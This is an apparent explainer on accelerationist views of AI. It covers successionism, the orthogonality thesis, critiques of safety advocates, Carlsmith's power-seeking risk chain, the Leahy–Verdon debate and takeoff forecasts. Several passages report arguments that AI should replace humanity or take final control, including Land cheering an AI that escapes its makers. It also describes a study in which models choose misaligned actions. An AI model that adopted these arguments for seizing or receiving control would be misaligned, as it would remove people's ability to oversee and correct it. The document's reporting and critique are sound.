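| d/acc | Technologies that protect people and spread power | Many independent groups, with some government rules and an emergency brake | Extinction, or permanent rule by a few people or by AIs |
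| Mechanize | The automation of all work | Nobody, because incentives fix the destination | Years of lost wealth |
| Race with China | American AI, chips and power supply | The US government, with companies and allies | A dictatorship that gets superintelligence first |
| Open-model advocates | The spread of AI to everyone | Users and independent developers | A monopoly held by a few companies or one country |
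| Left-wing accelerationists | Automation that frees people from work | Democratic planning and public ownership | Private owners who keep the gains |

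## Do accelerationists want AI to replace humanity?

Most people who want faster AI, whether to beat China or to free workers from their jobs, want it to benefit humans. A smaller number hold a view called successionism, which says it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humans as the leading form of intelligence. Humans might live on afterwards, much as chimpanzees do now, but some successionists wouldn't mind if humans died out.

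People arguing about successionism often conflate the claims that AI will replace humanity, that this would be acceptable, and that people should bring it about. Someone can believe the first claim without believing the other two. For example, in *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, Liron Shapira gives about a 50% chance that AI will have wiped out humanity by 2050, and he runs an interview show, Doom Debates, to warn people about it.

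### Who makes which claim

Hans Moravec, the roboticist from whom Land borrowed the comparison with clay crystals, made all three claims. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described a future in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In *Robot* (1999), he wrote that people should give these machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute", though he hoped humanity would have a comfortable retirement first.

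Land's best-known line on the subject, from "Meltdown", is a forecast that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future." He also approves of that outcome, and on his blog in the 2010s he cheered on an imaginary AI that escapes its makers and rebuilds the solar system as computing machinery. But he thinks nobody controls the process, so he has little to ask of people.

Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". He gave four reasons: no single authority or consensus governs the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over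 time.

Patel accepted all four steps, but they establish less than Sutton suggests. Sutton's conclusion covers people who improve their own minds, so it could come true without AI replacing anyone. The last step also describes only a tendency. An AI could be far better than people at research and still control no factories, courts or armies unless people handed them over or failed to guard them.

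Sutton goes further than the forecast. The summary of his February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, presents AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and concludes that people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". But inevitability is no reason to celebrate something, since death is inevitable too. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton has also argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, which may be true if they can suffer.

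Sutton told Patel that people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and be proud of them. Patel replied that Nazis were human too, so kinship doesn't guarantee that a successor will behave well. He would rather try to give AIs good values, as parents do with their children, without planning their whole lives.

Daniel Faggella, a market researcher who studies AI, makes the moral case for replacement most openly. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium in New York about creating a "Worthy Successor" to humanity. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), he said that people could "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes" or ask cosmic questions instead. He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it for now. In his view, AI might carry it much further and have experiences better than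 any human has had. Shapiro, who used to believe in replacement and now rejects it, describes Faggella in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026) as arguing that humans have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

Faggella has a reason to be careful that Land doesn't, because he wants humanity's successor to be worthy. A successor built in a hurry might end what he wants it to carry on.

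### Substrates and zombies

In their 2022 text, Jezos and bayeslord wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". A substrate is the material a mind runs on, such as brain cells or computer chips. They point out that most free energy lies outside the solar system and think intelligence will have to move into non-biological materials to spread to the stars. They say that working directly on this move is one of the best ways to help civilisation grow.

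So Verdon does want to bring about a transfer of intelligence to machines, though copying human minds into computers might achieve this as well as building new AI would. Having no allegiance to biology also doesn't mean the founders want to be rid of it. They just offer no protection to people who would rather stay as they are. They expect a morality centred on the human form to look as outdated one day as the belief that the sun circles the Earth. But astronomers gave up that belief because of observations, and it is hard to think of one that would show that human beings don't matter.

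One worry about moving intelligence into machines is that the machines might not be conscious. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for a being that behaves exactly like a conscious one but has no experiences. If zombies replaced humanity, they might build a magnificent civilisation that nobody could enjoy. For this reason, the cosmologist Martin Rees makes consciousness a condition for humans stepping aside, in an interview with Faggella titled *If They’re Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. The founders of e/acc see no need for this condition. They say, without giving evidence, that zombies will be "at a thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" compared with conscious forms of intelligence.

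The founders must be wrong if they mean "zombie" in the philosophers' sense. Success in competition depends on what a thing does, and a philosophical zombie does exactly what its conscious twin does, so neither can outcompete the other. The founders probably mean something looser, a very capable AI that has no experiences. Whether such an AI would be at a disadvantage depends on whether consciousness performs a function that an unconscious machine couldn't perform in some other way.

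The best evidence for the founders' view is that evolution produced conscious animals, which suggests that consciousness was useful or came with something that was. People also find it easier to reason about things they are conscious of. But nobody has shown that the experience itself produces these benefits, that a machine would need it, or that it helps machines compete with one another. Chess programs, which hardly anyone believes to be conscious, have been beating the best human players for about two decades.

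Even if being unconscious were a real disadvantage, an unconscious AI that already controlled the Earth could stop conscious rivals from ever appearing. And if the successors were conscious, they might still be miserable.

### Would a superintelligence have goals worth having?

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. The standard illustration is a superintelligence that turns the universe into paperclips. If the thesis is true, a successor to humanity could be brilliant and still do nothing of value, so people who are relaxed about replacement often reject the thesis.

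Lumpenspace, an accelerationist writer with about 22,000 followers on X, debated Shapira in 2026. He put the chance of a universe with nothing of value in it close to zero, and the chance of one with no biological humans at about 30%, probably within two generations. He said humans would be "superseded" and that he was fine with that, because little of what he values in humanity is also found in monkeys.

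Lumpenspace expects a superintelligence not to be boring, but he doesn't expect it to be kind by human standards. He argues that goals become more varied from a thermostat to an ant, a mouse, a cat and a person, and that people can also examine and change their own goals. He adds that the cleverest people don't devote their lives to sudoku. He thinks an AI with godlike abilities and insect-like goals could never exist, because becoming more intelligent changes what a mind wants.

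Shapira asked him to imagine a program that can find a strategy for any goal, and a user who types in "paperclips". Shapira then asked when the program would get bored if nobody had programmed it to feel boredom. In Shapira's view, a machine can pursue more intelligence purely as a means to another goal, just as a man whose only ambition is to buy a billion-dollar mansion would gladly become a better businessman than Jeff Bezos and still want the mansion.

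The row of animals is weak evidence against the orthogonality thesis, which is about what minds can exist. Every animal in the row came from natural selection, and the human descends from social apes. An AI has a different origin, so its goals needn't follow the same pattern. Lumpenspace also pointed out that people use contraception, although evolution selected them for having children. That does show that a mind can acquire goals that the process that produced it didn't select for. AI safety advocates use the same example to argue that developers can't count on an AI to want what they trained it to want.

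His argument from competition is better, because it could succeed even if the thesis is true. He allowed that a paperclip maximiser might be possible, but said that an AI that wants intelligence for its own sake would beat it. Shapira answered that the paperclip maximiser would also make itself smarter, for as long as that helped it to win. This seems right, and the maximiser may even have an edge. If each AI reached a point where better defences would help it more than further research, the maximiser would build the defences, while the other AI would be tempted to carry on with its research.

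Some of the disagreement is also about what "intelligence" means. The philosopher Reza Negarestani, whom *Artificial Will* contrasts with Bostrom, holds that true intelligence must be able to reshape its own goals without end. By that definition, a paperclip maximiser isn't truly intelligent, though it could still outwit everyone on Earth.

Land's attack on the thesis starts from a thought experiment in which Gandhi, who is against killing, refuses a pill that would make him want to kill. This suggests that an intelligent being will protect its present goals. *Book review: Xenosystems* includes a comment that quotes Land's alternative, in which the pill makes Gandhi far more intelligent but might change his values in ways "that cannot be anticipated". Land would take this pill, and he argues that anyone who gives a reason for refusing it relies on thought, and so admits that thought has the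 higher authority.

The commenter finds Land overconfident, and Land's argument does move too fast. People use thought to work out how to get what they care about, so a mother who refuses the pill because it might make her stop loving her children has thought about it perfectly well.

Even if Lumpenspace's prediction came true, the outcome could still be bad, because an interesting goal isn't necessarily a good one. He accepts that a superintelligence might fill the universe with things that look horrible to people, but trusts that a higher mind would see their value. He said an Australopithecus would be terrified by a modern city, and he is glad that such creatures never got to align us. Shapira thought people from 5,000 years ago were a fairer comparison, since they could understand a description of modern life. He guessed that at least a fifth of all humans who have ever lived would approve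 of modern life on the whole.

### Nobody has asked the people who would be replaced

People now alive haven't agreed to make way for a superintelligence, however good its interests might be. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes Altman as admitting that if he weren't involved in the work, he would wonder why the people doing it get to decide what happens to him.

Successionists reply that every generation gives way to the next without being asked for permission. Shapira named the economist Robin Hanson as the champion of this view, which treats AIs as our descendants. The founders of e/acc make a similar argument from evolution, saying that humans would never have appeared if every species among our ancestors had been scared of new branches.

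But parents usually live alongside their children for decades, have some influence on how they turn out, and are not killed by them. If AI killed people or took the resources they live on, they would lose years of life, and their own descendants would never be born. *Why I am not a successionist* compares human evolution from apes with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. The apes have successors in both cases, but only in the first are the successors their own descendants. As for the founders' version, humans are naturally pleased with how evolution went, but the species that died out might not have been.

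Sutton gives consent more weight than most successionists do. He told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". He also played down the loss of control, arguing that most people already have little influence over things like nuclear weapons, but people who have no say in a decision haven't consented to it. He called it aggressive to insist that the future must go the way one person wants, a criticism that would seem to apply to someone who builds humanity's successor without asking.

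A commenter on *Alignment and succession* defends a voluntary form of succession, in which people choose an AI as their descendant. That could work for a couple who would rather leave their house to a machine than have children, but a superintelligence that took charge of the world would affect everyone, including people who had refused.

### How many accelerationists are successionists?

Nobody seems to have polled accelerationists on whether they want AI to replace humanity. Vox calls support for replacement highly influential, because people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape American AI policy came to Faggella's symposium on the subject. But such an event attracts people who are interested in the idea, and even they disagreed. Some wanted to merge with machines and keep humanity going in another form. A researcher from a large AI company was cheerful about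 extinction, believing that something of the human spirit would survive in AIs because they had learned from human writing.

Probably only a minority of e/accs want AI to replace humanity. The founders wrote that only "parts of e/acc (e.g. Beff)" call themselves post-humanists, and a reader who sorted e/accs into camps for Katja Grace thought the camp that favours replacement was small. Lumpenspace wouldn't say he was on Beff Jezos's team, because he cares about intelligence and evolution but not much about thermodynamics.

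Several of the best-known accelerationists reject replacement or at least don't argue for it. Andreessen describes AI as something people own and control, and Buterin wants people to merge with it. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) recounts an interview in which the investor Peter Thiel was asked whether the human race should survive and hesitated so long that the interviewer remarked on it. He then said yes, and explained that he wants technology to transform people's minds and bodies.

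Elon Musk's position is less clear. According to Vox, Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for objecting to letting digital minds take over. In October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, took this to mean that Musk is ready to replace humans, though Musk didn't say in the post what should happen to humans afterwards.

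Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the term "AI successionism" hides how many people in Silicon Valley want something beyond humanity. Many of them object to separate AIs taking over, but hope to become posthuman themselves by enhancing their bodies or uploading their minds. Torres expects ordinary humans to die out in that case too, because they would be useless to the posthumans and use up resources. That could happen, but it isn't certain, since people have wiped out many kinds of animals but protect some they have no use for.

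Sympathy for replacement also exists outside accelerationism. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known campaigners against building superintelligence, wrote in 1998 that "my first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity", according to Arc. *Why I am not a successionist* complains that a large part of the AI safety community would accept replacement by an AI that was aligned and advanced enough.

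A related argument in late 2026 is about "handover", which means giving an AI final control over humanity's future while people go on living. An employee of a large AI laboratory told Teslo that handover wasn't his preferred outcome but was much better than everyone dying (Teslo, 2026, *Handing over humanity*). In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, and adds that the idea is extremely unpopular with the public.

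## What do accelerationists say about AI safety advocates?

Some AI safety advocates would eventually hand the future to an aligned AI, but accelerationists more often accuse them of wanting to control the future themselves. The accusation usually comes with a label such as "decel", which accelerationists still use mostly among themselves online, or "doomer", which has become an ordinary word. Kaste (2025) used "AI Doomers" in a report for NPR, the American public radio network, about people such as Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A few people have accepted the name, including Liron Shapira, who calls his show Doom Debates.

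On the internet, "doomer" originally meant someone who had given up hope, which hardly fits people who campaign to change the future. The people accelerationists call doomers also disagree widely with each other. Soares wants everyone to stop building superhuman AI, while others work at Anthropic and are trying to build it safely.

### Do safety rules protect big companies?

In his 2023 essay on AI, Andreessen borrows a theory about Prohibition from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was wrong, and bootleggers liked the ban because it made them rich. Andreessen casts sincere AI safety advocates as the Baptists. His bootleggers are AI executives who would profit from a licensing system that kept out start-ups and open-source developers, and he thinks the bootleggers usually get what they want.

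David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former adviser on AI, makes the same charge against Anthropic. According to *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026), he suggests that the company talks so much about safety because it wants rules that will handicap its competitors.

Some evidence supports this. In May 2023, when OpenAI was well ahead of its rivals, Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models. Rules also tend to cost small firms proportionally more. A $2 million audit would take 0.2% of a $1 billion budget but 20% of a $10 million one.

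A law can avoid that by exempting small developers. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would mainly have covered models that cost over $100 million to train, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not signed that year's letter calling for a pause. Andreessen's theory is a better fit for Elon Musk, who signed the letter while setting up xAI, a rival that needed time to catch up. But a company can support a good law out of self-interest, so people still have to judge each rule by what it would do.

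### Would safety advocates concentrate power?

Shyam Sankar is the chief technology officer of Palantir, a data company with large military contracts. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (2026), he compares effective altruists who warn about AI to Lenin's "vanguard", a small group that claims to understand the future and to have the right to make everyone else comply. Sacks has described these effective altruists' aim as "Global AI Governance", which he calls a power grab by bureaucrats and globalist institutions.

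Sankar's evidence is largely about money and connections. It shows that effective altruists have had influence, but not that they want to rule anyone. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, writes that Open Philanthropy, a funder with ties to effective altruism, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Many of Anthropic's early staff and backers also had ties to the movement, though neither Dario Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, has identified as an effective altruist.

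Some of the safety advocates' proposals are better evidence that their agenda could concentrate power. A worldwide halt would need inspectors in data centres and a way to punish violators. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine that countries should be willing to destroy "a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He was describing how states might enforce an international agreement, but whoever decided which data centres were rogue would have great power and could misuse it.

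Safety advocates can reply that continuing to develop AI would concentrate power, as enforcing a halt would. If AI becomes as capable as its developers expect, a few companies or one government may end up controlling it, whereas an enforced halt would at least leave nobody with a superintelligence.

Some critics also doubt that the accelerationists object to state power in general. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its newest models. Masnick (2026), on the technology site Techdirt, observed that investors who had accused Joe Biden of wanting to shut down powerful models were now cheering. This inconsistency suggests that some of them objected mainly to who held the power, though it doesn't show that their original fear was wrong.

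Sankar adds that effective altruists care about shrimp and refuse to put Americans first. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired the movement, answered a similar complaint from the White House. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), he points out that the charity evaluator GiveWell has directed $1.4 billion to organizations that should save over 340,000 lives. This is a good answer to the complaint about shrimp, but it doesn't address who should control AI.

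### Are their forecasts chains of unlikely steps?

Andreessen complains that people who predict catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis and never say what would prove them wrong. Others mock how many things would have to happen before the catastrophe. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) imagines well-paid researchers who worry that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones into people, causing a panic that ends all life. Greenwood isn't an accelerationist and wants AI to be regulated, as drones were, by experienced engineers who study realistic accidents.

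The AI safety literature does contain such a chain. In "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" (2021), Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, broke the danger into six steps and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build AI that plans and acts with great skill | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
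| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in very harmful ways | 65% |
| This continues until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10%. So Carlsmith, a careful believer in the danger, agrees that requiring many steps makes the outcome less likely. But the result also depends on how likely each step is, and six steps at 90% each would give 53%.

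People can also describe survival as a series of steps that must all succeed. Developers would have to notice that a system was misaligned, find a remedy, accept its drawbacks and get every rival to do the same. If each step had an 80% chance of success, the chance of all four succeeding would be only 41%. Carlsmith's list also covers only one route to disaster, leaving out others such as a terrorist using AI to design a virus.

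If the risk of AI killing everyone were only 5%, a year's delay would still be worthwhile if it removed about 15% of that risk. This holds even if AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived and only people now alive counted.

Andreessen's demand for a test is reasonable for some of the steps. Researchers can already check whether models pursue goals their developers didn't intend. But nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would take over, so anyone who waits for that evidence is accepting the risk.

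### Is AI safety a religion?

Andreessen also calls the movement a cult and places it in a long Western tradition of sects that expect the end of the world. Like these sects, it is a small group that believes it understands a coming catastrophe, and some of its members reorganise their lives around preventing it. Many effective altruists pledge at least 10% of their income to charity, much like a tithe.

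Accelerationists aren't the only people who say this. Torres (2026), who also opposes the accelerationists, calls effective altruism "a dangerous cult" in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*. Verdon's movement has religious features of its own, including a "thermodynamic god", a "will of the universe" and a hoped-for singularity.

Even if AI safety advocates behave like a cult, they could still be right that AI is dangerous. How a group treats people who disagree is a fairer test of whether it is a cult. On LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded, readers vote separately on whether a comment is worth reading and whether they agree with it. In 2025 Matthew Barnett of Mechanize wrote there that advanced AIs would probably matter morally even if their preferences looked meaningless to humans. Readers gave his comment 17 points for being worth reading and minus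 10 for agreement. A cult would more likely have expelled him, although a public forum may well be more tolerant than a workplace or a shared house.

### Do stories about hostile AI help to produce it?

Verdon has described pessimism as hyperstitious, meaning that it helps bring about what it predicts, and some accelerationists apply this idea to the text that AI learns from. A language model learns by predicting what comes next in an enormous amount of writing. If much of that writing describes AIs that deceive and kill people, a model that identifies itself as an AI might act the same way. On this view, safety advocates who write about these dangers could help cause them.

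Alignment researchers have tested the idea. In "Alignment Pretraining" (2026), Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The models differed only in the text about AI in their training data. The researchers trained one on the usual mixture of text and another on a version with most discussion of AI removed. They gave a third model extra invented documents in which AIs behave badly, and a fourth documents in which AIs face difficult choices and behave well. They then described situations to the models and asked them to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one.

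The model trained on the usual text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Extra stories of bad behaviour raised this to about half, and extra stories of good behaviour cut it to 9%. Removing most discussion of AI also helped, but much less than adding good examples did. When the researchers trained the models further to act as assistants, the differences shrank but didn't disappear.

The accelerationists have a point, but the models were small and were answering questions about imaginary situations, and a few more bad stories made much less difference than good ones. Developers could write the good stories themselves, which would be far easier than persuading people to stop publishing warnings. Many of the bad stories come from fiction, including films such as *The Terminator* that came out before most AI safety advocates began their careers. The result also partly supports the safety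 advocates, because if stray stories can change what a model does, its developers don't control it very well.

### Connor Leahy against Verdon

In February 2024 the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk released a roughly three-hour debate between Verdon and Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture. Verdon needed to show that people could develop AI faster and still recognise a danger in time to stop, while Leahy needed to show that AI could kill everyone and that waiting for clearer signs would leave too little time to act.

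Leahy started by asking whether society should ever ban a technology. He asked about a device that could make empty space collapse and destroy the universe, and later about publishing the blueprints of the F-16 fighter. Verdon avoided these questions for a long time and replied with a scenario about dangerous aliens. Leahy then pushed Verdon's goal of growth to an extreme, because he expects a superintelligence to pursue its goal that way. Verdon could fairly object that almost any goal sounds mad at that extreme.

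Verdon conceded that people might have to ban some technologies, and that policy and better institutions were worth working on, though he thought it was far too early to restrict AI. These are large concessions from someone whose movement calls for acceleration whatever the consequences. The remaining disagreement was about timing, but when Leahy asked how anyone would know that the right time had come, Verdon offered no criterion.

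Leahy reached his main argument only after more than two and a half hours. He said he couldn't predict which system would fail or when, but that a society that keeps rolling dice, with no plan to stop or to remove the bad faces, will eventually roll extinction. This is correct if the risk stays the same, since a 1% risk each year adds up to 63% over a century. If the yearly risk starts at 1% but halves every ten years as people learn from experience, the total never exceeds about 18%. Leahy gave little reason to think the risk from AI would stay constant, nor did Verdon give much reason to think it would fall like this.

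Two viewers later argued about whether to worry about superintelligence now, a question the debate had mostly not covered. One compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and said people would understand the problem much better when it was close. The other asked whether anyone would ignore a comet with a 10% chance of hitting the Earth in a hundred years.

### Do both sides want the same thing?

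Katja Grace thinks the fight between accelerationists and safety advocates is unusual because the side that wins power could still lose everything. In *Winning the power to lose*, Grace (2025) compares an accelerationist victory to a dog escaping its owner onto a road, where whether the dog has won depends on the traffic. She concludes that "the stakes put most of us on the same side", since everyone would benefit from a good future and nobody would benefit from being dead. On this view, the two camps disagree about facts, and each should hope that whoever has the better information gets to decide.

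This fits Andreessen, who wants people to flourish and thinks AI won't harm them. It fits others less well, such as Barnett, who leans towards acceleration and told Grace that his disagreements with safety advocates often come down to values. People who agreed on every forecast could still disagree about how much it matters if their ageing parents die because of a delay, or how bad it would be if unaligned AIs inherited the world.

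Lumpenspace also replied, calling doom quite likely if the word includes AI superseding humans and very unlikely if it doesn't. He doesn't mind that outcome, so his answer shows how values can affect what looks like a factual question.

Even people with ordinary human interests may want different things. An 80-year-old American has about a 5% chance of dying within a year, and a 20-year-old has about a 0.1% chance. If AI would end all deaths, and each cared only about staying alive, the 80-year-old should accept about fifty times as much added risk of death to get AI a year sooner.

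Another reader of Grace's essay answered that most accelerationists do think the danger is small, so the quarrel is probably more about facts than values. That seems likely for the movement as a whole, but some people who want to beat China accept that the danger is serious and think a rival's victory would be worse.

### Gebru and Torres on TESCREAL

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres think the two camps share far more than a wish to survive. They set this out in "The TESCREAL bundle" (2024). The name is an acronym for seven overlapping sets of ideas:

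- transhumanism, which aims to improve human beings through technology
- extropianism, a libertarian form of transhumanism from the late twentieth century
- singularitarianism, which looks forward to the singularity
- cosmism, which hopes to spread enhanced or digital minds through space
- rationalism, meaning the community around LessWrong
- effective altruism
- longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today

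Gebru and Torres trace these ideas to twentieth-century eugenics, partly through early transhumanists who were also eugenicists. They argue that doomers and accelerationists both expect AGI to bring either paradise or extinction, so both treat it as the most important project. Many doomers then conclude that careful people must build it first. Gebru and Torres say that fear of AGI has therefore helped fund its development, while present harms such as biased software and pollution get less attention. They would prefer engineers to build systems with a defined purpose, which others can test.

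Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, which supports part of this claim. The forum post *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* describes a similar alignment of views. It divides the debate into boosters, doomers and realists. Boosters and doomers, it notes, agree that AI is advancing very fast and that something like AGI may be a few years away. Realists accept that AI poses serious risks. They blame boosters for playing down those risks and doomers for focusing the discussion on existential risk.

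Critics of the acronym object that it groups people who have little in common. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. The writer Ozy Brennan argues that Torres takes philosophers' thought experiments out of context and treats separate philosophies as one movement. Many effective altruists mainly want to help poor people, and were astonished to be linked to eugenics.

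Even if this history is accurate, it doesn't settle the dispute. Two movements can share origins and some beliefs but disagree about what to do, and it still matters a great deal which is right. Their shared origins don't show that AI is safe or that AGI is far away, and many people outside these movements now worry about AI too.

### From trolling to government posts

In 2022 the jokes about effective altruists came from a few pseudonymous people in late-night audio rooms, but by September 2026 the American government was making them. Futrelle recounts that after Amodei suggested pacing AI development and technology shares fell, Trump wrote of "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers". Trump also told Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that the idea of AI taking over the world was a hoax.

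In the same week, the X account @DoWCTO posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist and the words "Americanism, not effective altruism". The handle stands for the chief technology officer of the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. The post appears to be official. Scribner and Singer attribute it to the department, as does Forlini (2026) in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. No Priors' *AI and the Future of Warfare* interviews Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, and its notes list the account next to his own.

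*P(doom)*, Mathur's (2026) article for the student newspaper of Imperial College London, describes a similar picture from 16 September with the caption "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country". The other reports don't give that wording, so it is less certain and may come from a second post. The caption resembles Trump's 2019 promise that America would never be a socialist country.

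Verdon mocked effective altruists as hall monitors, whereas the government presents them as disloyal and argues mainly that their caution would let China win. They are also a convenient target, since 70% of them leaned left and their average age was about 32 in a 2024 survey Forlini cites. But worry about AI is much more common than effective altruism. In a Politico poll Forlini also cites, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

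Ten days after that second picture, NPR published a guide to the people involved. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes the battle over AI as "not a clash between two opposing sides" but a debate among many. Semafor had already divided the technology industry into several factions in 2023, but the participants had changed since then. The people pictured in NPR's guide include Gebru, Amodei, Sacks and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist. Bannon had signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which puts him and Sacks on opposite sides although both support Trump.

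## Do leading accelerationists expect a decisive transition soon?

Accelerationists also disagree among themselves. They all want AI sooner, but they expect very different things from it. Whether one of them expects a decisive transition soon depends on four beliefs:

- how large the change will be, from something like electricity to the end of normal economic growth or of human control
- when AI will be able to bring it about
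- how sudden it will be once it starts
- how likely it is to end in catastrophe

People can combine views about the timing, speed, size and safety of AI progress in almost any way. Two forecasters might both expect AGI in 2040, but one might think superintelligence will follow within a month and the other within thirty years. Governments could react to a change that took thirty years, but probably not to one that took a month. Someone could also expect an enormous, sudden change and consider it perfectly safe.

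People who want faster AI development make very different forecasts. Leopold Aschenbrenner expects a huge change soon. In "Situational Awareness" (2024), he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected superintelligence by about the end of the decade. Ege Erdil of Mechanize also expects a huge change, but much later. In 2025, he thought AGI was 30 years away or more. David Sacks seemed to expect a more ordinary technology. In August 2025, he praised the latest models as great engineering and called AGI overhyped.

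### Verdon's smooth singularity

In his founding text, Verdon looks forward to a technocapital singularity, but on the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023 he doubted that there would be a sudden break. He wasn't sure he believed in a fast takeoff, a leap from human-level AI to something far beyond it within days or months. He also rejected a "hyperbolic singularity" and expected "just one big exponential".

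The difference is mathematical. If something starts at size 1 and grows at a rate k, then after a time t its size is

exponential: e^(kt)

hyperbolic: 1 / (1 − kt)

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, whereas in hyperbolic growth the rate rises in proportion to size, so doubling the size doubles the rate. Suppose two quantities start at 1 and initially grow at 10% a year. After five years the exponential one has reached 1.65 and the hyperbolic one 2. After nine years they have reached 2.5 and 10, and in the tenth year the hyperbolic one becomes infinite. Nothing real can do that, and Verdon pointed out that the speed of light alone limits how fast a civilisation can expand.

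Growth that is exponential rather than hyperbolic can still be fast, and Verdon didn't specify a rate. A quantity that doubles every 20 years grows by 41% in a decade, while one that doubles every six months grows about a millionfold.

His argument about information is more useful. He had spent nearly ten years applying AI to the engineering of matter, and had found it much harder than people who expect sudden swarms of nanobots think it is. An AI has to learn how matter behaves from experiments or accurate simulations, which are expensive, and acquiring information takes a minimum amount of computation and energy. This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence alone could transform medicine or manufacturing overnight. It applies less well to mathematics and software, where a program can often check an answer in seconds. AI research is largely software, though it also needs long training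 runs on scarce chips.

Verdon returned to the subject in June 2026, when the physicist Steve Hsu interviewed him for the documentary *Machine God* at Manifest, a forecasting conference in Berkeley. In the interview, which appears in the Manifold podcast episode *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, Verdon said that AGI is a singularity only in the sense of a "coordinate singularity".

In physics, this is a place where a system of coordinates fails although nothing unusual happens. At the North Pole, for example, every line of longitude meets and nobody can say which one a bear is standing on, but the ice is ordinary ice. The case Verdon had in mind is the horizon of a black hole, the surface from which nothing can return. The standard formula for distances near a black hole includes the factor

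1 / (1 − R/r)

where r is the distance from the centre and R is the radius of the horizon. At the horizon r equals R, so the formula divides by zero. Physicists later found other coordinates in which the problem disappears. They can also calculate a measure of curvature that is the same in all coordinates, 12R²/r⁶. At the horizon it has an ordinary finite value, but at the centre, where r is zero, it becomes infinite. The horizon is therefore an artefact of the coordinates, while the singularity at the centre is a real feature of the theory.

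Verdon compares human abilities to the coordinates of a map. People measure machines against themselves, so human-level AI looks to them like the map's edge. He thinks progress will continue smoothly past that level and into abilities people lack entirely, such as perceiving quantum systems directly. He also thinks machines have a long way to go. They still can't handle the everyday physics that a useful robot needs, and once they can, he expects them to master biology and then matter at the quantum scale.

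Verdon's black hole comparison supports less than he wants it to, because a change can be smooth for the people living through it and still be fast and irreversible. An astronaut who fell into the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way would feel nothing special at the horizon, which Verdon himself called "the point of no return". But the astronaut could never get out, and would reach the singularity at the black hole's centre within about a minute. Verdon mentioned that singularity but called it a different story.

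Human-level AI may also be a real threshold, not an arbitrary point on a scale. If AI does 90% of research work almost instantly and people do the remaining 10% at their usual speed, research goes ten times faster. If AI's share rises to 99%, research goes a hundred times faster, and if AI does everything, people no longer limit the speed. The last few percent therefore speed up research more than all the rest, however one measures intelligence. Chips and experiments would still set limits, as Verdon says.

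He told Hsu and the documentary's makers that doomers had expected human-level AI to improve itself overnight because they didn't understand optimisation theory or the thermodynamic limits of computing. Those limits are real, but if Extropic's hopes for its chips are realistic, today's machines must be far from reaching them.

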